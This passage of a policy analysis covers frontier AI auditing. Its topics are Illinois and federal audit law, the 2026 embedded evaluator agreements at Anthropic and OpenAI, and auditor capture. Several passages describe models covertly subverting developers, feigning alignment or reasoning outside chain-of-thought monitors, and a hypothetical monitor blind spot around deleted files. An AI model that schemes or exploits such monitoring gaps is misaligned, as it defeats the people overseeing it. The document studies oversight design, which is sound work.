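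The usual reply is that other industries let inspectors see secrets under controlled conditions. Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts that expire, access limited to what each person's role requires, on-site reading rooms and records of every file an auditor opens. Illinois lets companies impose similar rules. The EU binds its experts to professional secrecy, and the Commission must assess their security before appointing them. These protections address the objection to auditing in general, but they don't justify every kind of access. If an evaluator can run the necessary tests while the weights stay on the company's servers, the regulator shouldn't take a copy of the weights.

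The EU's rule on logging conflicts with one of these protections. A record of what testers did helps identify a tester who steals secrets, but it also shows the company what they were testing. The regulation allows the Commission to switch off the company's logs only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. The Commission could resolve the conflict by keeping its own tamper-evident record, which an independent person could open if secrets leaked.

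### Self-incrimination

A company that opens its records may give prosecutors evidence against it. In Orkem v Commission (1989), a competition case, the European Court of Justice held that the European Commission could demand documents and factual answers but couldn't make a company admit that it had broken the law. If the same rule applies to AI, a regulator could request test logs but couldn't demand that a company explain why its safeguards were illegal. American companies have less protection, because the Supreme Court held in Hale v. Henkel (1906) that a corporation can't rely on the Fifth Amendment's privilege against self-incrimination, although individual employees still can.

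Companies under investigation in the EU also have the right to see the documents behind the preliminary findings, and a few of their outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the whole file without redactions.

The practical worry that the threat of a fine makes companies guarded is harder to dismiss. If engineers stop writing down their doubts, auditors lose some of their best evidence. Legislators could reduce this risk by treating companies more leniently for problems they find and report themselves than for problems an auditor discovers. Illinois takes a small step in this direction, since its penalties depend on the severity of the violation and its ban on misleading statements exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

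### Box-ticking

Critics of mandatory audits expect companies to produce paperwork that satisfies an auditor without making anyone safer. The Illinois law is vulnerable to this because each company writes the framework its auditor will use. Suppose a framework requires tests for hacking ability whenever the company "substantially" changes a model, but defines "substantially" so narrowly that most updates don't count. An auditor could find full compliance even if those updates went untested. The state can also fine a company for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

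The law has some defences. The framework must be public and explain how the company decides that a change is substantial, so outsiders can criticise a weak definition. The auditor also has to examine internal controls in detail. But the Act calls for "generally accepted auditing standards", and few exist yet for frontier AI. A single public standard, as in the FRONTIER Act, would prevent companies from setting their own test, provided the verifiers didn't compete by being lenient. The EU's approach is the least exposed to box-ticking because the Commission can ask questions the company hasn't prepared for, though it has yet to show that it can do this well.

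### State laws, pre-emption and the new Congress

Developers that operate across the United States would rather follow one set of rules than a different set in each state. Obernolte's office says the FRONTIER Act would prevent a patchwork of state requirements. For now the requirements differ only modestly, since the three state laws share most of their definitions and thresholds. To reduce duplication, Illinois will also let a company comply through a federal law instead, but only if that law requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires.

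Congress could override state laws entirely, which is called pre-emption. The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could displace the frontier laws of all three states. The FRONTIER Act itself would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on developers over catastrophic risk. Trahan's office has said the bill would "federalize" the existing frontier laws (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

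Whether this would help depends mostly on timing. Illinois audits begin in January 2028. If Congress cancelled them before the federal government had licensed any verifiers, developers could go a year or more without a mandatory state or federal audit. A safer bill would keep each state duty in force until its federal replacement was working.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. According to the Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. The old Congress sits until 3 January 2027. If it hasn't passed the bill by then, the bill will lapse and its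 sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

A Democratic majority would give Trahan's party control of the committees, but President Trump would still have to sign the bill unless Congress overrode his veto. Audits may be easier to agree on than pre-emption. Saxena reports that in September Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, named third-party auditing as one of the ideas that both large developers and safety advocates already supported. Pre-emption has opponents even among Republicans. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Chip Roy, a conservative from Texas, called it a "non-starter". Until Congress acts, the Illinois deadline stands, and the companies it covers have about a year to find auditors and agree on what those auditors may see.

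## Setting the terms for evaluators who work inside the developer

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to let evaluators work inside their companies, and both then had to turn the promise into contracts. Such a contract has to specify what the evaluators will examine, how long they can stay, which systems and people they can reach, who is on the team, what they can publish and whether they may also work for competitors. These terms are hard to write because a clause that protects the company's secrets can usually hide a safety problem too.

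### The September pledges and the talks that followed

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded evaluators in a September essay as a first step towards moderating the pace of AI development. He wanted them to be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express. On 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators access like an employee's. A few days later OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". It added that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing, and that developers should be able to protect sensitive information.

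Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation.

The private talks were harder. Two people familiar with them told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that published findings would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators would take know-how to rivals. One of the two people said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

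Both companies disputed parts of this account, which relies on unnamed sources. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before had control over their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it would redact confidential information but wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

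On 14 October METR published its own proposals. According to Reuters, METR wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day, and OpenAI announced its four agreements a month later.

### The agreements compared

Anthropic is sorting its outside evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. The third tier adds access close to an employee's, and METR is the only organisation in it.

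OpenAI has no published tiers. It negotiated a separate task and separate access with each of its four assessors.

| Agreement | Task | People and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Six people with office space | Similar to the company's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories |
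| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models could work covertly against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour and staff | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions; special rule for what employees say |
| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run; a broader test of monitoring is not yet final | Limited to one training run at first | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI expects public reporting from its assessments |
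| OpenAI and Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Selected models, evaluations, results, safety case documents and staff | Public version without results on models used only internally |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Analysing models' internals during training | Researchers working inside the company | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish what it learns |

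### Scope

A developer has sensible reasons to want the evaluators' task defined in advance. Its engineers have to prepare models, data and computing power for them, and without a defined task the evaluators could spend months reading unimportant files. But the evaluators want room to follow leads that nobody anticipated when drafting the contract.

OpenAI and Apollo settled on four claims, which Apollo will assess in two stages. According to the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, the claims are that training did not reward models for subversion (covert work against the developer's intentions), that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The list is good because the claims support each other. For instance, if monitors could not detect that reasoning, a lack of recorded attempts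 is weak evidence that the models made none.

METR's first assessment at OpenAI is narrower. OpenAI chose the training run, but METR can set its own priorities within it and change its experiments as it learns more. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope was "less expansive" than METR's October proposal for an alignment assessment that would broadly survey misalignment. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, the subject of a separate proposal it published in July.

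Mowshowitz points out that none of OpenAI's four assessors will check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is a serious gap because a company can test its models well and then ignore the results. At Anthropic, METR can assess the company's practices as well as its models, so it could compare a release decision with the policy meant to govern it.

A better compromise would be for the contract to fix the main question but let evaluators spend some of their time, say a fifth, on leads they choose themselves. It could also let them report any serious problem they find outside the agreed scope.

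### Duration

Short engagements let a developer correct bad terms before they become permanent. They also suit narrow questions. For example, METR's staff needed only three weeks at each company to find new vulnerabilities in that company's internal monitoring.

Broader questions take longer because evaluators first have to learn how the company works. Gomez and colleagues found a gap of roughly 110 days between major model releases. Apollo's four months are slightly longer than that, so its team may be able to watch one release from start to finish. Transluce's six weeks might not include a release.

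Transluce and OpenAI have said they intend to do a second assessment, covering more models and including information on how test results influence release decisions. This would fill part of the gap in scope. But they aren't obliged to do it, and an evaluator hoping for deeper access next year has a reason to be lenient this year. OpenAI could remove that pressure by committing to the second assessment before it sees the results of the first.

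Infobae reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking supervision, in which examiners are based at the largest banks. Bank examiners can stay after an unwelcome report because the law puts them there. An embedded evaluator needs a minimum term and a notice period to get even part of that protection. Press accounts of the METR agreement mention neither an end date nor a guaranteed minimum term.

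### Systems and records

Evaluators have gained a lot of access in a short time. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors had tested early checkpoints and final launch candidates of its o3 model. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol through an interface that gave it access to the final model, a version without guardrails and the raw chain of thought. OpenAI's November agreements can also cover source code, training data and monitoring systems.

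However, the two companies start from opposite defaults. METR's team at Anthropic starts with roughly the access that the company's own risk assessors have, and Anthropic lists what it withholds. OpenAI starts with what it agrees each assessment needs, so evaluators there have to know what to ask for, and they can't request logs from an internal tool they have never heard of. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible, poses security risks or would compromise intellectual property. The intellectual property exception could cover nearly everything about how a company trains its models.

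Anthropic's three exclusions are easier to defend, but each could matter to a safety assessment.

- **Customer data.** Customers haven't agreed to let METR read their conversations. But some misbehaviour may appear only there, so METR may need Anthropic to supply anonymised examples, and Anthropic would choose them.
- **Legally privileged material.** A company has to be able to talk to its lawyers in confidence. If lawyers lead the internal review of an incident, though, its most candid documents may be out of reach. American law protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts, so a contract can still entitle evaluators to the original logs.
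- **Model architecture.** A rival would value this information highly. It may also affect safety, because a new design could let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, and monitors that read the chain of thought would then catch less. The company could at least tell evaluators in writing whether a change in architecture has made monitoring harder.

A written answer of this kind is weaker than inspection. The evaluators should identify it in their report as the company's claim.

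### Contact with staff

Anthropic's employees can share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, apart from the excluded categories. The company is encouraging this, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. An engineer who thinks a test looked odd can therefore mention it to METR informally, and METR can ask to see the test.

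OpenAI's assessors can have substantive conversations only with employees on an approved list. They have to involve management before talking to anyone else, according to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, a second-hand account of NPR's reporting. The assessors also have no access to Slack, where employees message one another. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

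OpenAI has some reason for caution. Interviews take up employees' time, and an engineer might reveal a trade secret without noticing. An approved contact can also direct evaluators to the right data much faster than they could find it themselves. But managers know which employees have doubts, and they could leave those people off the list of approved contacts. Even if they don't, an employee who hears that an evaluator has asked management for permission to talk to her may well say less.

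METR's proposal of private interviews would address this problem more directly than a longer list. The company could brief all its employees on the excluded categories and then let evaluators approach anyone. During the October talks, the companies also discussed having employees observe the evaluators as they worked. Accounts of the final agreements don't mention observers. An observer might prevent theft during a computer session but would defeat much of the purpose of an interview.

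### Choice of personnel

In many cases OpenAI approves each member of an assessor's team, according to Mother Jones. OpenAI can justify some vetting, since a single dishonest evaluator could steal valuable material. But it could also reject a persistent critic, or a former employee who knows where the problems are. It may never have to reject anyone, because an assessor eager to start work could nominate only people it expects OpenAI to accept.

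Anthropic has published four conditions for outside evaluators. Evaluators should have enough expertise to notice when a test has failed, for instance because a model is pretending to be aligned. They should also have financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and the freedom to publish without prior restriction. Anthropic's first-tier evaluators don't have that freedom, so they aren't yet fully independent by the company's own standard.

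The European Commission lets a company object to its outside experts but not veto them, which would be a useful model for choosing the individuals who work inside the developer. A private agreement could require the developer to give a written reason for any objection, based on security or a conflict of interest, and let an arbitrator decide disputes. The evaluator could then publish how many people the developer had rejected, without naming them.

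### Publication

Developers usually want to review a report before it is published. This lets them correct mistakes and remove details that would help an attacker, but it also lets them soften criticism. As recently as June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR disclosed at the top of the post. The communications team's involvement suggests that security was not the only concern.

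METR had already tried a different procedure with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May. METR describes these steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and answered questions about how it used and monitored them.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. Until it had approved any, it could leave without METR announcing its departure.
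4. METR wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve.
5. One week before the planned publication date, METR sent them a draft as a courtesy. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

The companies gave up their veto over the public text but kept control of many of the facts in it. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships affected the report. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, dropped some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions and wants clearer disclosure rules.

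Anthropic's agreement with METR improves on this procedure because the company can't block METR's assessments of its risks, incidents and practices. The public announcement also makes it much harder for METR to leave quietly, since people would ask why it had left.

First-tier evaluators at Anthropic have much less protection. Anthropic says that requiring approval before publication gives new evaluators time to learn how its models work and build a working relationship. This is reasonable for a first report, but the company decides when an evaluator moves up a tier, so a new evaluator could avoid conclusions that might delay its promotion. A fixed rule, such as allowing publication without approval after two completed reviews, would reduce that temptation.

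### Redaction

Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that the parties defined beforehand. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. UA.News gives the categories as customer data, privileged information and architecture, while Infobae lists the same three as information employees can't share with METR. If both are right, the redaction clause mostly covers accidental disclosures, because METR should rarely have such information.

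The Apollo agreement gives OpenAI a wider right to request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

Suppose Apollo finds that OpenAI's monitor would miss a certain kind of sabotage because it never examines files that an agent deletes. An attacker could use that detail, so OpenAI would have good grounds to ask Apollo to remove it from the public report. Readers might then learn only that the monitor has an important weakness, not whether an engineer could fix it in a day or the company would have to redesign the whole system.

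Readers therefore need someone who has seen the missing material to judge the redactions. METR (2026) did this in its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. It read the unredacted original and assessed the company's redactions against four criteria, including how much they covered. Evaluators could do the same for cuts to their own reports by stating how many redactions there were, which category each belonged to and whether any changed the strength of a conclusion. This summary would make excessive redaction embarrassing without revealing any secrets.

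### The attestation rule

Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing what its team learns by talking to OpenAI employees, unless Apollo can establish the finding independently or OpenAI confirms it in an official statement. If OpenAI declines to confirm a finding, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off part of a monitoring system for a week because it was slowing a training run. Apollo would first look for logs that showed the gap, and if it found them, it could publish the finding on that evidence. If the logs no longer existed or fell outside its access, it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report that it had requested an attestation on monitoring and hadn't received one, but it presumably couldn't repeat what the engineer had said.

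Readers would then have trouble telling whether OpenAI refused because the engineer was wrong or because she was right about something it preferred not to confirm. The company would also learn from the request that somebody had talked. If only four people on the approved list worked on that system, managers could probably guess who it was.

The rule most limits findings about conduct that leaves few records. Evaluators can check a claim about a model's test score by running the test again, but they can't do this with a claim that managers discouraged staff from raising concerns, or that everyone knew a safety review was a formality. Interviews are often the best evidence for such claims, and several employees who independently describe the same pressure may be quite convincing. Their matching accounts may still not be enough under Apollo's agreement, depending on what counts as establishing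 a finding independently.

OpenAI still has a fair reason to want some check. Employees can be mistaken, and evaluators shouldn't publish an accusation based on an offhand remark without investigating further. Staff may also speak more freely if they know evaluators can't quote them. In its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, METR used a lighter safeguard by trying to indicate where its conclusions depended on non-public evidence, including interviews, so readers could give those conclusions less weight.

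A deadline would improve Apollo's rule. If OpenAI didn't answer within ten working days, for example, Apollo could publish the claim, marked as unconfirmed and without any details that might identify the source. Evaluators could also be allowed to publish without attestation when several employees separately gave the same account. The company could add its reply to the report.

### Bans on working for rivals

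To keep know-how from reaching competitors, the companies discussed barring people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. A ban covering a whole organisation would be far worse for evaluators than one covering individuals. METR's *Featured Research* lists past partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. If each company demanded exclusivity, METR would have to choose one, and the others would lose access to one of the few organisations with relevant experience.

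Anthropic and METR reached a compromise. The six people work under enforceable agreements, and METR keeps the rest of its staff, including researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, away from that work. METR has since been able to sign an agreement with OpenAI too.

Because of this separation, a METR researcher who discovers a way around OpenAI's monitoring may not be able to warn colleagues at Anthropic, even if the same method would work there. Colleagues outside the team also can't check the team's evidence, so METR loses some of the internal review that would normally catch mistakes. A contract could let evaluators share general descriptions of safety flaws after the affected company has had time to fix them. Computer security researchers already handle software vulnerabilities in much this way.

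### Whether OpenAI has kept Altman's pledge

Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's pledge because the pilots are short and assessors lack Slack access and face limits on whom they can talk to. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation before he left the company, wrote that the new framework treats auditors like contractors hired for particular tasks.

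According to Mowshowitz, three critics of the November terms are safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. All three think the terms are a retreat and make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says that in his last week he saw auditors negotiating over small improvements in access and asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" The firings may have influenced the researchers' views, but they had worked closely on an outside investigation and knew what such access looks like in practice. Mowshowitz adds that the firings could make remaining employees more reluctant to talk to assessors.

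OpenAI says no industry standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. It describes the agreements as a first phase and expects the relationships to deepen. It says it developed its protocols with input from the assessors, and that they balance deep access against security and confidentiality. ITPro quotes the company as saying the assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord.

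That last claim is plausible, because the Accord asks only for an independent outsider to check whether safety controls work as intended, but Altman promised more. Unlike OpenAI employees, the assessors can't message staff without asking management to join the conversation, and on that point alone the November terms fall short of employee-like access. The lack of an industry standard doesn't explain the difference, since Anthropic had announced broader terms a month earlier.

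To settle the argument in its next phase, OpenAI could follow Anthropic in naming an internal team for comparison. It could then give assessors the same tools and contacts as that team and publish a list of exceptions.

### What six people can cover

Evaluators with generous access can still lack the time to use it. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier developer. He expects the METR team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with risk reviews, training documents and incident reports. He works for a vendor and offers no measurements, but Apollo's agreement illustrates his concern.

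Six people working for four months provide 24 person-months, or six for each of Apollo's four claims if the time is divided equally. That includes the time needed to learn OpenAI's systems and write the reports. Six person-months could be enough to test a monitor or examine how a training run rewarded the model, but not to read everything OpenAI's agents have done inside the company.

The evaluators would have to take a sample. If they read n randomly chosen transcripts and find no attempt at subversion, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about:

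r = 3 / n

With 3,000 transcripts, the limit is 0.1%. If OpenAI's agents had completed a million tasks, up to about 1,000 attempts could have gone unseen, even if the evaluators recognised every attempt they read. Concentrating on behaviour that OpenAI's monitors have flagged would be more efficient, but it would miss whatever the monitors missed. AI agents can read many more transcripts, but METR and Redwood Research found them less reliable than human researchers on the Hugging Face material.

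A team of six is small compared with the bank examiners Anthropic cites as a comparison. Large American banks have had resident teams many times that size. In 2012, regulators reportedly had around 100 examiners based at JPMorgan Chase, with legal powers and decades of established procedure, but they failed to prevent the bank from losing about $6 billion on derivatives trades. A larger team therefore does not guarantee effective oversight. Comparing headcounts directly is also misleading, because JPMorgan had far more employees and business lines than Anthropic.

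METR's more specific problem is that several projects need its specialists at once. Besides the Anthropic team, it has an assessment to do at OpenAI and tentative plans for another exercise across several companies in late 2026. According to METR, it also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report in October and November. It had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so trained people may be scarcer than money, and the separation between teams prevents it from moving staff freely.

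For now, six people can investigate a few important questions thoroughly, or check a sample of many decisions. Their reports should state which records they examined, how they chose them and what they had no time to read. Krell's test is whether Anthropic adds embedded evaluators as its models become more capable. The contract could require both sides to reconsider the team's size before each major training run, while there is still time to recruit people.

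## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Anthropic and OpenAI each chose the evaluators who now work in their offices, and can choose others next time. This can bias the evaluators' reports even if neither company asks for a favourable one, because an evaluator who wants to be invited back may spend an extra week checking a damaging finding but accept a reassuring one immediately.

An overseer is captured when it serves the interests of those it oversees. Money is the most familiar cause, but an auditor who refuses the client's money can still be captured in other ways.

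### How capture happens

A fixed fee does little harm if the auditor receives it regardless of the findings. The hope of another contract is more dangerous, and harder to ban, because the client doesn't have to promise anything. Other business with the client adds to the pressure. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Enron provided only a small share of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the Houston partners who handled the account depended on it, which shows that a client can capture a large firm through a few of its people.

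Evaluators may also have a personal stake. Koivula and Tlaie point out that some come from AI companies and may still own shares they can't yet sell. Others may hope to work for a company they are assessing. Excluding everyone with past ties to the developers would leave very few evaluators.

An auditor who takes no fee still needs the developer's permission to see anything. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products give it an incentive to keep relations "cordial". METR's dependence showed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other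 developers. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had redacted this evidence, and did so, but it will need Anthropic's consent to see such evidence again.

Long familiarity has a similar effect. Evaluators who know a company's engineers well learn more from them but may find it harder to accuse them of carelessness. METR, for example, works in a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and it has disclosed that people on one of its evaluation projects had close personal relationships with company employees.

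### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that auditors' reports depend on who chooses and pays them comes from factories in Gujarat, India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different way of hiring pollution auditors there.

Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute had had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year and reported to the factory and the state regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certificates for false reports. But the factories chose and paid the auditors, and hardly anyone checked the readings. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical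 textile factory cost around 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 factories subject to the audit rule in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new four-part system and left the other 240 under the old one.

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
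2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks, in which they measured the same pollutants at the same places again, usually within a couple of weeks. They did this for a random 20% of the auditors' readings, and the auditors knew the odds.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

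Near the end, the colleges also measured pollution at some factories under the old system, without the auditors there expecting it. Those auditors had reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, low enough to comply but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

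The new system reduced these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The auditors' particle readings still clustered just below the limit more than the colleges' did, which shows that some false reporting continued.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading complied if the factory was in the new system. The improvement therefore can't be explained by honest firms joining the new system and dishonest ones staying out. Changing the incentives made a large difference in Gujarat, although other researchers had argued that auditors who are deeply involved with a client find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

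Factories in the new system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at other factories (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, at the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. This fits how the regulator enforced the limit. It threatened to close factories or cut off their utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was just above the limit.

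The average fall in pollution is less certain than the fall in false reports, because a few factories under the old system had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300.

The researchers couldn't isolate the effect of each part, since every factory in the new system got all the parts. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the timing of the bonuses wasn't randomised. The researchers argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, back-checks are a weak deterrent if a reputation for leniency still wins clients, and random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work.

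### What may not carry over to AI

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. AI evaluation has a few dozen organisations in total, and only a handful have worked inside a frontier developer. A lottery among three qualified evaluators would still stop the developer from choosing the most lenient, but all three would expect to work with that developer again.

Auditors also need much longer to learn a frontier developer's systems than to measure smoke from a chimney. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they must first learn a client's books, and the same argument applies to auditors of AI developers.

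Back-checks would work for some AI audits. A second team could rerun a capability test on a stored copy of the model, with the same tools and budget. A judgement that a company's safety argument is weak would be harder to back-check, because two honest experts might disagree. Fining evaluators who hold the minority view would encourage them to agree with the others even when the others are wrong.

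The Gujarat regulator could cut off a factory's electricity. Most AI developers have less to fear from a bad report, so more truthful auditing might not change their conduct as much. The gain in truthfulness could also be smaller, because Gujarat's auditors were inventing readings and there is no public evidence that AI evaluators do anything comparable. In a field this small, a fabricated result could also ruin an evaluator's reputation, though Duflo and colleagues warn that reputation hasn't kept reporting reliable even in very concentrated American markets.

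The experiment is therefore good evidence that developers shouldn't choose and pay their own auditors, but it doesn't reliably show how much would improve if they stopped.

### What an adverse finding costs the auditor

A simple calculation shows why occasional back-checks may not be enough while the client controls renewal. Suppose an auditor has a $2 million contract, and an adverse finding would cut the chance of renewing it by 40 percentage points. Honesty then costs the auditor 0.4 × $2 million = $0.8 million in expected revenue. If there is a 10% chance that someone will check the report, the penalty for hiding the finding has to be more than $8 million to outweigh that cost. In general:

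P > (k × V) / q

Here P is the penalty, k is the fall in the chance of renewal, V is the value of the contract and q is the chance of a back-check.

The figures are illustrative, but the formula shows which changes help most. Gujarat's 20% rate of back-checks would halve the necessary penalty from $8 million to $4 million. At the original rate, the penalty would have to double to $16 million if back-checks exposed only half of the softened reports they examined. Other business with the client affects the penalty even more. If the auditor also sold the client $20 million of consulting, and an adverse finding put that income at the same risk, the penalty would have to exceed $88 million.

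Few nonprofit evaluators could pay even $8 million. A regulator could instead ban a dishonest auditor from the field, but a ban deters only auditors who expect to earn enough from future work. Reducing k is much easier. If the developer has no say in who gets the next contract, k is close to zero and an honest report costs the auditor almost nothing. Back-checks would still help catch careless work.

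### Boeing and the bank examiners

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every detail of a new aircraft, so it lets some of the manufacturers' employees approve designs on its behalf. Under the arrangement Boeing used from 2009, the company selected, paid and managed these employees. An engineer who refused to approve a part could therefore delay a project that mattered to her managers.

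Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. A congressional investigation found that some of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew of safety concerns but didn't pass them on. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA now has to approve each company employee who acts for it, and it can fine companies that interfere with these employees' work. In 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing had made retaliation less likely by reorganising the unit these employees work in, but that managers could still affect their pay and their risk of being laid off.

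According to some insiders, banks have captured the examiners to whom Anthropic compares METR, even though examiners should be much harder to capture because banks can't dismiss them. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. He described a culture in which staff were afraid to speak up and deferred to the banks, partly because they relied on the banks' goodwill to get information.

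Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in 2011 and examined Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and she secretly recorded her superiors pressing her to change that view. The New York Fed dismissed her in 2012. It denied that her findings were the reason, and she lost her lawsuit.

The Federal Reserve has since moved more decisions about the largest banks to Washington, away from the people who deal with each bank every day. It also rotates examiners between banks. Senior examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they have supervised, and in 2016 the Federal Reserve extended this rule to more of them. Nobody has shown how much these changes reduced capture, but they address familiarity and the prospect of future jobs, which are the risks that remain when the auditor's pay is secure. An embedded evaluator faces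 the same risks, and unlike a bank examiner it can also lose its place at the company.

### The evaluators' letter and the companies' replies

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture, a consulting firm, would be its first embedded evaluator. On the same day, AI researchers published their open letter on evaluators' minimum conditions. Besides control of findings and access, it deals with ties to the companies. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, it wants evaluators to be "meaningfully independent", which means at least that:

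- frontier AI companies shouldn't own or govern the organisations that evaluate them;
- the evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with those companies;
- the evaluators shouldn't accept any payment or reward that depends on what they find.

The letter's three minimum conditions allow fees. A developer could pay an evaluator a fixed annual fee and meet all three, even if the evaluator feared losing next year's contract. A renewal could count as a reward that depends on the findings, but this would be very hard to prove.

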